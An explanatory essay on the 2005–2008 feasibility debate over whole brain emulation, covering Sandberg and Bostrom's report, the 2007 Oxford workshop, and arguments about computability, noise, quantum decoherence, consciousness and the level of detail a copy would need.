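# Whole brain emulation as a route to machine intelligence: the feasibility debate of the mid-2000s

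## What whole brain emulation proposed, and who was proposing it

Whole brain emulation is a proposal to turn a particular brain into software by scanning it finely enough to record its cells and their connections, building a computer model from the scan, and running the model. If the copy is good enough, it behaves as the brain did. The older and looser name is "uploading". Between about 2005 and 2008, a small number of neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers argued over whether this would ever be possible. The idea attracted people interested in machine intelligence because a working copy of a human brain would be an intelligent machine, and its makers might not need to know what intelligence is.

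*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, was the fullest technical statement of the proposal in this period.

### Neurons, spikes, synapses

A neuron, or nerve cell, collects signals from other cells through branching fibres called dendrites. When the combined input is strong enough, it sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down another fibre, the axon. A neuron's spikes look much alike, and mainly their timing and frequency vary. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist who modelled rat brain tissue in the mid-2000s, compared spikes to digital zeros and ones in Discover's *The Man Who Builds Brains*, though he doubted that single spikes hold enough information to account for perception.

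A synapse is a junction through which one neuron affects another. At most synapses, an arriving spike releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. The strength of this effect varies between synapses and changes with experience, so a copy that reproduced the wiring but not the strengths would probably lose much of what the brain had learned.

The usual estimates for the human brain in this period were about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, or one thousand to ten thousand synapses per neuron. Gross (2008), in *From Structure to Function*, gave more than a hundred billion neurons and some hundred trillion synapses. Collin and Whitfield-Gabrieli (2023), in *Mapping the multimodal connectome*, gave a lower figure of roughly 86 billion neurons, but the difference is too small to affect any of the arguments.

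A map of the brain's connections is called a connectome. Sporns, Tononi and Kötter (2005) proposed the word in *The Human Connectome* for a description of all the elements and connections that form the human brain. Some researchers use it for a map of the connections between brain regions, and others for a map of the connections between individual neurons. The regional map is far too coarse to build a copy of an individual brain from.

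### Scan, interpret, simulate

Sandberg and Bostrom divided the work into three capabilities. To scan a brain, a laboratory would preserve it chemically, cut it into pieces small enough for a microscope, and image every piece. Each cut would have to lose so little tissue that a fibre severed on one face could be matched to its continuation on the next. Neuroscientists already did this with small samples, but a whole brain would involve far larger volumes and allow far less damage. The process would also destroy the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom considered methods that would leave it intact, but thought their prospects poor.

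Interpretation is the step that turns brain images into the wiring and numerical settings of a model. Software cleans up noise and distortion, traces each cell through the stack of images, finds the synapses and sorts the cells into types. It then has to estimate properties the images show only indirectly, such as the strength of each synapse. The result is a database of one brain's parts.

A computer then loads the inventory and repeatedly calculates each part's next state from its present state and inputs. The equation used to calculate the next state of a neuron or synapse is its update rule. The computer needs enough memory to hold the inventory and enough speed to update it in a reasonable time. It also has to simulate a body, and possibly the body's surroundings, because a brain's activity depends on input from the senses and on the effects of its commands to the muscles.

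The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator is a program that reproduces the inner workings of one machine on another, so that a laptop can run an old console's games, for example. Sandberg and Bostrom used the word for a model with all the properties that matter to how a system works, and "simulation" for a model with only some of them, although the third step is still called simulation. It is hard to say which properties of a brain matter, and much of the dispute over feasibility was about that question.

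Two other kinds of brain-inspired work were easy to mistake for emulation. One was reverse engineering, in which a researcher studies part of the brain, such as the visual cortex, to find out what it computes and then writes a program that computes the same thing, perhaps in a quite different way. She no longer needs the brain once she understands the principle, whereas an emulation keeps all the particulars of one brain, whether or not anyone has found the principle.

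The other was the artificial neural network, a program made of many simple units that add up numbers from their neighbours and pass on a result. The units are loosely modelled on neurons, but their connections do not come from measurements of a brain. Programmers choose a layout, and a learning procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections until the network does its job. The language models of the 2020s are networks of this kind. In *The Blue Brain Project*, Markram (2006) did not want such networks for his own purposes because there are always many ways to engineer a function, so a simplified network that does what a patch of cortex does is no proof that cortex does it that way. This matters for copying a brain, though not for an engineer who wants only the function.

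### From Moravec to Kurzweil

The idea is much older than any technology for carrying it out. Sandberg and Bostrom traced it to the scientist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined artificial parts gradually replacing the living brain, and to Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* (1956), in which a central computer stores the citizens' minds between lives. Philosophers of mind used it as a thought experiment, mostly without asking whether it could be done.

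Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, brought a technical scenario for brain emulation to general readers with his book *Mind Children* (1988). *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from the book, describes a robot surgeon operating on a patient who stays awake throughout. Instruments in the surgeon's hand map the top few millimetres of the brain and record its pulses, and the surgeon writes a program that imitates that layer. The patient can press a button to let the program stand in for the tissue, and release it to switch back. When the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and moves down a layer, until the skull is empty. Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation was unlikely to begin this way, because the equipment would have to read living, changing tissue while seamlessly replacing it.

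Moravec's surgeon relies on a "comprehensive understanding of human neural architecture", so this version of copying still requires people to understand how brains work. Moravec proposed copying as a way for people to keep up with intelligent machines, not as the way to create them. He expected intelligent machines to come from robotics, with researchers adding abilities a few at a time, much as evolution had done with animals.

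In *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures*, a report for Xerox, Ralph Merkle (1989) estimated what it would take to map the connections of every cell in a human brain with electron microscopes, which use a beam of electrons to show things too small to see with light. He assumed about 70,000 sections, each a thousandth of a millimetre thick, and a resolution of 10 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) in all three dimensions. At that resolution, a brain of 1,350 cubic centimetres contains about 1.3 × 10^21 picture elements. A thousand microscopes costing half a million dollars each could record them in three years. The main obstacle was analysing the images, which would have cost $340 billion at the computing prices of the day. Merkle expected those prices to fall a hundredfold every decade, reducing the cost to $34 million in twenty years. He estimated that the whole project would cost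 about a billion dollars and described the result as "only a few decades away".

The figure depends heavily on that extrapolation and on image-analysis software that no one had written. Merkle acknowledged both, and ended with a list of twenty assumptions. He also acknowledged that he concentrated on structure and said little about how the cells behave electrically, which a working model would also need. Sandberg and Bostrom called his report the first careful analysis of brain emulation, which is accurate for its analysis of the scan. His hope for artificial intelligence was closer to reverse engineering than to emulation. He thought that studying natural nervous systems might lead researchers to the principles of intelligence sooner than starting from nothing. In 2005 Sporns and colleagues wrote that there was still no connection matrix of the human brain and no coordinated effort to make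 one.

Robin Hanson, later an economist at George Mason University, turned copying the brain into a forecast about machine intelligence. Nine years in AI research had left him with the impression that designing an intelligent system from scratch might be one of the hardest tasks people ever attempt. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) asked what would happen if computers reached the power of the brain well before anyone knew how to program them to think. He supposed that neuroscientists could by then model small units of the brain, such as single cells or synapses, well enough to say how each one responds to its neighbours. Somebody could then take a brain apart, record every unit and connection, and build a model that acts like the original, without knowing how the whole produces thought. Most of the essay is about the economic consequences, which Hanson expected to include rapid copying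 of workers and a steep fall in wages. The order of events he described at the start shaped the later debate, but it was only a supposition, and he noted that many AI researchers disagreed with him about how hard their problem was.

Many more people met the subject through the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* appeared in 2005. According to a review on the website Fourmilab, the book predicted that the computing capacity of a human brain would cost about $1,000 by around 2020, and that "reverse engineering and emulation" of brain structure would produce machine intelligence indistinguishable from human intelligence by around 2030. Hanson's argument depends on distinguishing reverse engineering from emulation, and Kurzweil emphasized the former. In a Computerworld interview carried by Computerwoche, he said that the amount of data about the brain was doubling every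 year and that researchers could turn the data from a region into a detailed mathematical model rather quickly. He expected those models to supply the software for machine intelligence, a claim that drew separate objections.

### Why the mid-2000s

Hanson's scenario needed fast computers and detailed brain data, and by 2005 there was visible progress on both. Supercomputers had passed 250 trillion floating-point operations per second (FLOPS, the usual measure of computing speed). Markram thought such speeds made it reasonable to start building biologically accurate models of brain tissue. On 1 July 2005, his institute in Lausanne and IBM launched the Blue Brain Project to build them, beginning with a small piece of rat cortex.

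Microscopists, meanwhile, were automating the slowest part of their work. When Merkle surveyed the field in 1989, people still analysed the images by eye, and he could find no fully automated reconstruction of nervous tissue. By the mid-2000s, machines could do much of the cutting and photographing. Some shaved a block of tissue inside the microscope and photographed the fresh surface after every cut, and others collected the slices on a continuous tape. Software for tracing the cells lagged behind.

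Anders Sandberg gave much the same explanation in the abstract of a talk for the Oxford Martin School. He wrote that copying a brain into a program had long been a science fiction scenario, and that advances in neuroscience, imaging and computing had made larger and more complete simulations feasible. He added that the goal is well defined, so one can analyse its feasibility and perhaps even its timing. This makes emulation easier to study, though no nearer. He and Bostrom contrasted emulation with artificial intelligence, where they saw no clear measure of how far off success was.

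### The Oxford workshop of May 2007

On 26 and 27 May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute brought together people from computational neuroscience, brain scanning, computing, nanotechnology and neurobiology to discuss what would have to happen before emulation became feasible. Sandberg and Bostrom thank thirteen participants by name, including John Fiala, Kenneth Hayworth, Bruce McCormick and Randal Koene, who worked on scanning or modelling brains. Merkle, Hanson and the philosophers Toby Ord, Nick Shackel and Rebecca Roache also attended, as did Robert Freitas, who wrote on medical nanotechnology, and Eugene Leitl, who in 1995 had sketched a way to emulate a person from a frozen brain.

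The participants were not a cross-section of neuroscience. Merkle, Hanson and Leitl had all been writing about the idea for more than a decade. Others were still involved many years later. The programme of the Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) lists Hayworth, Koene and Todd Huffman, another of the thirteen, as presenters and Sandberg as a chair. People willing to spend two days on a remote possibility usually find it interesting, and that does not make their technical arguments any worse. But their opinions, such as their answers to an informal poll on how much detail a copy would need, are those of interested specialists and a poor guide to what the average neuroscientist would have said.

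The organisers excluded discussion of social and economic effects, ethics, personal identity and theories of mind. Sandberg and Bostrom said these discussions would go better with a fuller understanding of the brain, and left them to future workshops. Their report therefore treats emulation as a problem of reproducing the brain's activity and behaviour, and does not examine whether the copy would be conscious or would be the same person.

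In *Scientists as Parrots*, a blog post from just after the meeting, Hanson (2007) wrote that most of the dozen or so people there were scientists who scan and model brains. (Only about half of the thirteen people listed fit that description.) He described the scientists as careful about complications but mostly excited and optimistic about emulating large brain areas and even entire brains, eventually human ones. When someone asked whether they would like to produce a consensus statement on feasibility and rates of progress, they worried about their funding. Their work was expensive, they usually described it to funding agencies in other terms, and they expected those agencies to react badly to the words "whole brain emulation". Hanson concluded that scientists tell funders what funders want to hear, and he wished for betting markets that would show whether the agencies had good reasons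 for their negativity.

One of the organisers gave a more complicated account in a comment under the post. The scientists already found this kind of work hard to fund, whatever they called it, and they disagreed about whether explaining the larger goal would help or do harm. Both accounts come from people sympathetic to the project. Both also mention the worry about money, which is reason enough not to treat the absence of a public endorsement as private disbelief. Neither person reports anyone in the room giving a date for a human emulation, so the optimism Hanson described is compatible with almost any timetable.

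The meeting produced no consensus statement, so Sandberg and Bostrom wrote up the outcome themselves. They revised a paper that had circulated among the participants, adding suggestions made before, during and after the two-day meeting, and published it in 2008 as a "first draft". They followed a standard from the writer Nick Szabo, who held that anyone designing a technology that does not yet exist should list the untested assumptions and propose experiments that could disprove them. One assumption on their list, which Hanson had made but Moravec had not, is that understanding a brain's parts and their interactions is enough to emulate it, without a total understanding of the brain.

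## The argument for copying a brain without understanding it

Sandberg and Bostrom set out the assumptions behind brain emulation on one page of their 2008 report. Simplified and put in order, these assumptions form the following argument.

1. Computability: a digital computer can calculate everything the brain does that affects behaviour.
2. No need to understand the whole: it is enough to know the brain's parts and how they act on one another.
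3. Scale separation: at some level of detail between atoms and the whole brain, a model can leave out everything smaller and still behave correctly.
4. Tractable components: scientists can understand the parts at that level well enough to model them accurately.
5. Tractable simulation: a computer that people could really build can run the model.
6. The brain and a simple body are enough: the model has to include the brain and some parts of the body, and can leave out the rest.

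Proponents of whole brain emulation concluded that a model containing all the parts of a particular human brain, at the right level of detail, would behave as that brain did. Its makers would then have an intelligent machine even if nobody knew how the brain produces intelligence.

None of the six premises guarantees that anyone can get the measurements, so the argument shows at most that a copy would work if someone had the data.

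Two of the premises, computability and the claim about understanding, are philosophical. They concern what kind of thing a brain is, and people have mostly argued over them with thought experiments, though evidence could count against either. The other four are empirical. Biologists can find out whether the brain has a convenient level of detail and how much of the body a copy needs. The two tractability premises are predictions about what scientists and engineers will manage to do.

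The case for computability rests on the physical Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, can compute anything that a physical process can compute. If the thesis is true and brain activity is a kind of computation, a computer can do it too. The thesis does not imply that the computer would finish in a useful time, so the argument needs a separate premise that the simulation is tractable.

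Sandberg and Bostrom also discussed two assumptions that are missing from the argument above: physicalism, the view that everything about the mind depends on physical facts, and multiple realizability, the view that the same mental state can occur in different materials. A copy could be conscious only if multiple realizability is true. If the copy only has to do what people do, they thought that emulation "does not appear to depend on any strong metaphysical assumptions". This is fair unless computability counts as a strong assumption, as some critics think it does. People in the field still argue in much the same way. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional tests to guide complex “fidelity“ tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, see "no fundamental reason" why a simulation with enough biophysical detail could not behave indistinguishably from the person.

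### Knowing the parts without knowing the whole

A neuroscientist may know how a patch of cortex connects and how its cells respond to signals without knowing what it contributes to thought. Sandberg and Bostrom held that the first kind of knowledge is logically separate from the second, and that emulation needs mainly the first, in the form of a database of parts and their update rules. Suppose that the brain ties the features of a concept together by making groups of neurons oscillate in step. An emulation that reproduced the neurons accurately would produce the oscillations without anyone programming them, even if its makers didn't know that the brain worked this way.

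One of the better illustrations comes from a critic, Ari Schulman. In "Why Minds Are Not Like Computers" (*The New Atlantis*, 2009), he imagined someone given a long list of instructions, each about as simple as checking whether two numbers are equal. The person can follow them all correctly, and so work out the order of the books on a shelf, without ever learning that the numbers stand for titles.

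Sandberg and Bostrom thought the makers would need some understanding of the brain. Somebody has to know which measurements matter and recognise whether the model is behaving properly. How much understanding this takes in practice was disputed.

A more basic objection is that the whole may shape the parts. Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, compared emulation to modelling a swarm of gnats one gnat at a time and expecting the swarm's movement to emerge. He doubted that brains work this way, drawing on Todd Feinberg's theory that no level of the brain's organisation stands above the others and all work at once. If so, Shores argued, the emulation's makers would have to understand the higher levels before they could program the lower ones.

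The fact that a brain's parts work together does not by itself mean that copying it requires a theory of the whole. In the solar system, every body pulls on every other, yet astronomers predict the system's motion by calculating the pull on each body in turn, without a separate theory of the whole system.

 

Holism would defeat the premise only if the whole brain affected its neurons other than through their inputs. Shores quoted the neuroscientist Roger Sperry, who thought that mental properties govern the flow of nerve impulses, which may be such a claim. But Sperry also held that those properties depend directly on what the neurons do, so a model with the right neurons might reproduce them too.

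Schulman himself objected to the assumption of scale separation. Engineers design a computer's layers to be separate, so a processor can run a web browser without any information about browsers, and a person can use the browser without knowing about processors. Nobody designed the brain to have separate layers, and its chemistry alters moods and thoughts while experience alters its structure. He saw the brain as a "tangled hierarchy" and thought a copy might have to include every level that affects the mind.

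The analogy with computers proves nothing, but the large-scale behaviour of some natural systems can be predicted without tracking their small-scale detail. Sandberg and Bostrom gave the example of a laser, which physicists can model without following each atom, and the counterexample of turbulence, where they cannot ignore the small eddies. The argument requires only one level at which the brain resembles the laser, and that level need not be the neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that emulation would be infeasible if experiments showed that no such level exists.

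Schulman granted that duplicating the mind at a very low level might be possible, but thought the result would disappoint because its makers would not understand it, and so would have no idea how to control, improve or use it. This seems too strong for a copy of a human being. Employers get useful work from people by asking for it, without understanding how their brains work. His point about improvement is stronger, since a copied brain would be about as hard to redesign as the original.

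The premise about the body has been less contentious. Some philosophers hold that the body is part of the mind, and that a brain without a body would not think. *Everything and More* (Mandelbaum, 2022), though otherwise sceptical of emulation, treats this as a small obstacle, because anyone able to copy a whole brain could surely supply it with senses, movements and some objects to interact with. The spinal cord is a slightly harder case, because some learning takes place there. It has about 13.5 million neurons, roughly a ten-thousandth of the brain's number, so including it would add little work. Sandberg and Bostrom thought a generic cord might also do, though the copy would then need months to relearn how to move.

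### What counts as a copy

Sandberg and Bostrom gave a formal version of the difference between simulation and emulation. Let x(t) be the state of the original system at time t, a list of numbers that covers everything relevant about it. A rule f gives the next state from the present state and the input I, and a rule g gives the output:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

The model has its own state X(t) and its own rules F and G. It simulates the original if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the original if F is also the same as the original's rule f, apart from a relabelling of the states. The outputs then match because the inner workings match, not because G was chosen to make them match.

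*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) adopted the distinction and illustrated it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if a user asks about a childhood event that the diary does not mention, it will probably make something up, because a diary contains far too little information to reconstruct the writer's brain. An emulation would either have the writer's memory of the event or report that it had none. The report also distinguished a model's type from its accuracy, so a model can qualify as an emulation and still be a poor one.

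No model of a brain could strictly meet the definition for long. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow into large ones. A simple example is a rule that doubles a number and drops the whole part. If two copies of the rule start a millionth apart, the gap doubles at every step, and after about twenty steps their values are unrelated. Likewise, a model with the right F would still diverge from the brain, because no scan will capture the starting state perfectly. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that even three neurons can form a chaotic system, and thought it very plausible that the brain contains chaotic dynamics.

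They answered that brains are noisy anyway. Synapses are unreliable and voltages fluctuate, yet people still have meaningful thoughts. If someone could start the same brain twice from the same state, noise would soon make the two runs diverge, so even the original brain could not meet the strict definition. They suggested a softer standard, in which the model's errors are smaller than the brain's own noise. The copy would still diverge from the original, but along a path the original might have taken.

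This is a reasonable standard, though they only sketched it. Noise pushes a neuron in varying directions, but an error in a model may push it the same way every time. If every excitatory synapse in the model were slightly too strong, each error could be well below the noise and the network's activity could still grow out of control. A full version of the softer standard would have to account for how errors add up as well as how large they are.

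### From a parts list to a person

Success can also be defined more or less ambitiously. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished nine criteria for it, and someone who wants only machine intelligence does not need to meet the last two.

| Criterion | What it takes | Does machine intelligence need it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at one size scale, with their properties and interactions | As a step |
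| 1b. Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a brain | As a step |
| 2. Brain database | The scan and the parts list, combined into a record of one brain's components | As a step |
| 3. Functional brain emulation | A running model with broadly brain-like activity, such as sleeping and waking states | As a step |
| 4. Species-generic emulation | The full range of human behaviour and learning | Yes |
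| 5. Individual emulation | Activity closer to the original brain's than to any other's, with most of its memories and skills | Useful, perhaps not essential |
| 6a. Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a social role, such as a normally human job | Yes |
| 6b. Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the kind the original brain would have had | No |
| 6c. Personal identity emulation | Being the same person as the original, or a continuation of that person | No |

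The natural test of machine intelligence here is whether a machine can do a human job, because an employer can check that without settling any question about inner experience. Emulating a specific person would help a machine pass this test, since a copy of a trained accountant should already know accounting, while an emulation of a generic human brain might need years of teaching.

An individual emulation might not be a useful worker, although the numbering of the criteria suggests that one leads to the other. A model could resemble one person's brain more than anyone else's and still be badly impaired, just as a person who has had a stroke still resembles her earlier self more than she resembles her neighbours. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledged that it is not obvious how the sixth group of criteria relates to the earlier ones, and they mainly examined the first five. A copy could also meet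 the definition of emulation but run far too slowly to hold a job.

### Analog signals and random events

Many people doubted that a digital computer could reproduce a brain because brains are analog. A digital machine represents a quantity in steps, whereas the voltage of a neuron varies continuously. Sandberg and Bostrom called this doubt surprisingly common, and replied that the steps can be as small as one likes. If a computer stores a signal with M bits, the ratio of the signal to the rounding error, in decibels, is approximately

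20 log10(2^M)

Storing a voltage in 8 bits allows 256 steps and a ratio of signal to rounding error of about 48 decibels, while 16 bits allow 65,536 steps and about 96 decibels. A neuron's voltage swings over roughly 100 millivolts when it fires, so the steps would be about 0.4 millivolts with 8 bits and about 1.5 microvolts with 16. Recordings from brain tissue have background noise of tens of microvolts. These recordings are made outside the cells, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that 8 bits would be too coarse and that 16 would keep the rounding error well below the noise. Ordinary computers routinely use 32 or 64 bits.

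A stronger form of the objection relies on infinite precision. In theory, a machine that works with exact continuous quantities could compute things that no Turing machine can. Noise makes such precision very unlikely in a brain, as in any physical device.

Shores answered this reply with what he called an argument for noise. He cited work by A. F. Murray on artificial neural networks, in which analog noise helped the networks learn by pushing them to try new settings, and concluded that emulation needs analog noise because it varies continuously. Murray's work is a reason to put noise into the model, but Shores gave no argument that a brain could benefit from differences in the noise too fine for a 32-bit number to represent.

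Randomness raises a similar problem, since computer programs are deterministic and some events in the brain seem to depend on chance. Switching on a gene or operating a single synapse can involve so few molecules that individual collisions matter. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed adding random numbers to the model, either from a program whose sequence takes a very long time to repeat or from a physical device that uses quantum events. This would fail only if the brain's noise contained a hidden pattern that mattered, and they knew of no evidence for one.

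Shores thought the brain's noise might be what Benoit Mandelbrot called "wild" randomness, in which extreme events are far more common than under a bell curve and each event affects later ones unpredictably. This makes individual events hard to predict, but an emulation only needs noise with the same statistics, and programs can generate noise with frequent extremes and long-lasting effects. The variation in a neuron is also limited, because its voltage has physical bounds.

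His last point is stronger. A faithful copy of a slot machine should produce its own unpredictable results, not repeat the original's. By the same reasoning, a copied person with her own noise would gradually diverge from the original, perhaps until she became somebody else. This matters to anyone who hopes to survive as a copy, but not much to an employer, who needs the copy to remain competent and has no use for two people making identical decisions.

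### Quantum effects

A quantum system can be in a superposition, a state that combines several arrangements at once, and quantum computers work by manipulating such states. The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed that the brain does this too, in its microtubules, hollow protein tubes that help cells keep their shape. If they were right, an ordinary computer could not practically emulate a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a brain has about 10^16 microtubules. Even if each one stored only a single quantum bit, an ordinary computer would have to keep track of 2^(10^16) arrangements.

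The main reply came from the physicist Max Tegmark, who calculated in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (1999) how long superpositions would last in the brain. Contact with the surroundings destroys them, a process physicists call decoherence. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane. If a neuron were in a superposition of firing and resting, those ions would be both inside and outside the membrane, in positions about 10 nanometres apart. One collision with a water molecule or another ion would fix an ion's position and destroy the superposition of them all. With a million ions exposed to collisions, the superposition would last about 10^-20 seconds. For microtubules, Tegmark obtained about 10^-13 seconds.

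The relevant activity of neurons takes between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, at least ten billion times longer than a superposition would last in them. Changing the assumptions does not narrow this gap much. Tegmark found that even an imaginary neuron with only one ion crossing its membrane would lose its superposition in about 10^-14 seconds.

The estimate for neurons is hard to dispute, and later debate has mostly concerned microtubules. According to *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (2025), Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski recalculated the times to allow for shielding and other effects that might protect the superpositions. Rosa and Faber, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, disagreed with parts of that recalculation and found the Penrose-Hameroff model incompatible with decoherence, but they did not accept that Tegmark had ruled out every quantum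 theory of the brain. Estimates still differ widely. *Physical Principles of Quantum Biology* (2025) cites a range of 1 to 100 femtoseconds, with Tegmark's figure at the upper end, while Mavromatos, Mershin and Nanopoulos (2025), in *On the Potential of Microtubules for Scalable Quantum Computation*, argue for about a millionth of a second.

A millionth of a second would still be a thousand times shorter than a single spike. It could be long enough for quantum effects inside one microtubule, because in the model Tegmark examined, a disturbance crosses a short tube in about half that time. But this longer estimate comes from a theoretical model whose developers are still proposing experiments to test it, and even a confirmed quantum effect would matter to emulation only if it changed what neurons do.

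The physicist Henry Stapp made a different argument in a reply with the same title as Tegmark's paper, *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000). In his theory, the mind acts on the brain through quantum effects that survive decoherence and are different from those that quantum computers use. If he were right, a model of the brain's physical parts might behave wrongly because it left out the mind's influence. That would defeat the argument for copying, but there is no evidence that such an influence is needed to explain behaviour. In an informal table, Sandberg and Bostrom rated quantum computation, analog computation and true randomness "very unlikely" to be necessary, but accepted that the first two would be profound problems if they were.

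### Could software be conscious?

On 30 November 2006, Kurzweil debated the Yale computer scientist David Gelernter at an MIT event marking seventy years since Turing's paper on computable numbers. KurzweilAI published the transcript as *Gelernter, Kurzweil debate machine consciousness* (2006).

Gelernter argued that no software would ever be conscious. A program is a set of instructions that any suitable machine can run and a person can carry out by hand. He could imagine himself working through any program without creating a new consciousness, and he saw no logical difference between doing this himself and having a computer do it. Kurzweil replied that the thought experiment seems convincing only because people picture a small program. A brain has about a hundred trillion connections working at once, and he thought consciousness emerges from complexity on that scale. Gelernter answered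 that one slow computer can run all those processes in turn, so running them in parallel only adds speed.

Gelernter is right about parallel processing, but his own argument depends on imagining himself executing a program billions of pages long, which nobody can imagine in any detail. He admitted that he did not know what would happen if he did this, and put the burden of proof on those who expected consciousness to appear. Kurzweil objected that the same reasoning would show people to be unconscious, since a neuron only moves chemicals around. When the moderator, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, asked each man what would change his mind, neither gave an answer.

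Gelernter and Kurzweil were much closer on behaviour than on consciousness. Gelernter said he could see software producing "powerful unconscious intelligence", and he advised anyone with practical aims to forget about consciousness. He also pointed out that nobody gets wet in a simulated rainstorm. Kurzweil replied that simulated creativity produces real ideas. Kurzweil's answer is the relevant one for machine intelligence, because a correct proof or a sound diagnosis is just as useful whether or not the system felt anything.

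The argument for copying therefore does not depend on answering Gelernter. If physical events in neurons cause a person to speak and move, a model that reproduces those events will produce the same speech and movement, whether or not it is conscious. Consciousness would affect this claim about behaviour only if it changed what neurons do, as in Stapp's theory, and the model left that effect out. The error would then show in the copy's behaviour.

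Mandelbaum raised a doubt that bears more directly on the job test. He found it plausible that a belief is whatever plays the role of a belief, in any material, but much less plausible that the same is true of experiences and motives. A worker without motives would do little work. But motives affect behaviour through neurons and muscles, so if they depend on brain chemistry that a wiring diagram omits, the model would need to include that chemistry.

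## How much detail a working copy would need

A working copy of a brain might have to include its chemistry, or might work without it, and the same is true of many other details. A model of every atom would presumably miss nothing, but nobody could build one. The proposal therefore depends on scale separation, the premise that a model can reproduce what the brain does without including detail below some scale. Sandberg and Bostrom did not claim to know that the brain satisfies this premise, but they described how experiments could test it.

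### Where small details stop mattering

Large-scale behaviour can become independent of small-scale detail when the two differ by orders of magnitude in size, time or energy. Engineers design computers this way. The voltage in a circuit can take any value within a range, but the next circuit treats every high value as a 1 and every low value as a 0, and outputs a clean voltage. Small disturbances disappear at each step instead of adding up. An emulator of an old computer can therefore copy its logic operations and ignore the electric currents behind them.

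In turbulent water, eddies of many sizes pass energy to slightly smaller ones, so a modeller has no natural scale at which to stop adding detail. Engineers can predict the average drag on a wing using rough formulas for the small eddies, so Sandberg and Bostrom slightly overstated the problem when they called large-scale prediction of turbulence impossible without simulating the entire small scale. But those formulas can't be used to predict where a particular eddy will be a minute later, and a copy of a person would have to get more than the averages right.

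Small events in the brain can have large effects. Sandberg and Bostrom cited an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced sensory decisions. This is a reason to doubt models that average over groups of neurons, but it leaves open whether the molecules inside a neuron matter. Sandberg and Bostrom thought a model might be able to leave out detail below the level of the synapse, replacing the chemistry there with a simple rule for the strength of the signal. Or it might have to track the concentration of each substance, but not individual molecules.

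The proposal would fail if there were no scale below which finer detail could be ignored, because any practical model would then leave out causes that affect what the brain does next. Its programmers could adjust it until it matched a set of recordings, but they would have no reason to expect it to match in situations they had not recorded. The result might still help biologists study one process at one scale, but it would not be an emulation.

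Sandberg and Bostrom's test was to model a small piece of nervous tissue at several levels of detail and compare each model with the real tissue. If a coarse model does what the tissue does, scale separation exists for that tissue at that level or a coarser one. The model only has to reproduce the functions that matter, so someone must first decide what those are. A failure is harder to interpret than a success, because the model may have the right level of detail but the wrong parameter values. A success with one kind of tissue may not carry over to another.

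### Eleven levels and a poll

At the 2007 workshop, John Fiala set out a scale of possible models, which Sandberg and Bostrom adapted for their report. From level 4 to level 10, each level includes what the previous one does and adds to it.

| Level | Name | What the model keeps track of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information and the rules for processing it, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Brain areas, each with its own function, and the connections between them that all members of a species share |
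| 3 | Analog network population model | Populations of neurons and their connections, with activity averaged over time |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Adds the firing of neurons and the changing state of synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Adds voltages, currents, ion concentrations and the channels in the cell membrane |
| 6 | Metabolome | Adds concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolic products in each part of the cell |
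| 7 | Proteome | Adds concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | Adds the way proteins join into larger structures |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Adds the places of those structures inside the cell |
| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | Adds the position of each molecule |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

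Coarse models require more understanding of the brain than fine ones. To write a level 1 model of memory, a programmer has to know what memory computes, knowledge that copying was supposed to make unnecessary. At level 10 she needs to know little more than the mechanics of molecules, which physicists understand well, but she has to find out where all the molecules are and then calculate their movements. Moving to finer levels replaces a small amount of very complex information with a huge amount of simple information. A programmer who doesn't know how the brain works therefore has reason to choose a fine level, but finer levels require more scanning and computing.

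The finest levels are still far out of reach. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, simulations of individual atoms typically cover picoseconds to nanoseconds, or a few microseconds on the best machines, while important events in a single ion channel can take milliseconds or seconds. They thought it unrealistic to simulate even one neuron this way for a useful length of time, and expected these simulations to supply numbers for coarser models. At level 11, Sandberg and Bostrom suspected that the main obstacle might be quantum limits on what a scan can measure, more than a lack of computing power.

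Answers to an informal poll at the workshop varied, with an apparent consensus for levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models. Another two suggested that a copy might need elements of levels 8 and 9, at least at first, because the makers of an early emulation would not yet know which details they could safely remove. They thought most of a mature emulation could run at levels 4 and 5. Fiala thought that level 4 was the minimum for capturing what is specific to one brain, and that level 6 or finer was probably necessary to capture everything the cell's chemistry contributes to its computations. Others put the minimum for an individual brain at level 5.

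These answers were not based on experiments. After reading the report, a reviewer on the blog Conscious Entities made much the same guess. He wrote that a car depends on its molecules, but a simulation can model it as pistons and cylinders. He thought the equivalent level for the brain was probably somewhere below the neuron, detailed enough to distinguish neurotransmitters without tracking individual molecules.

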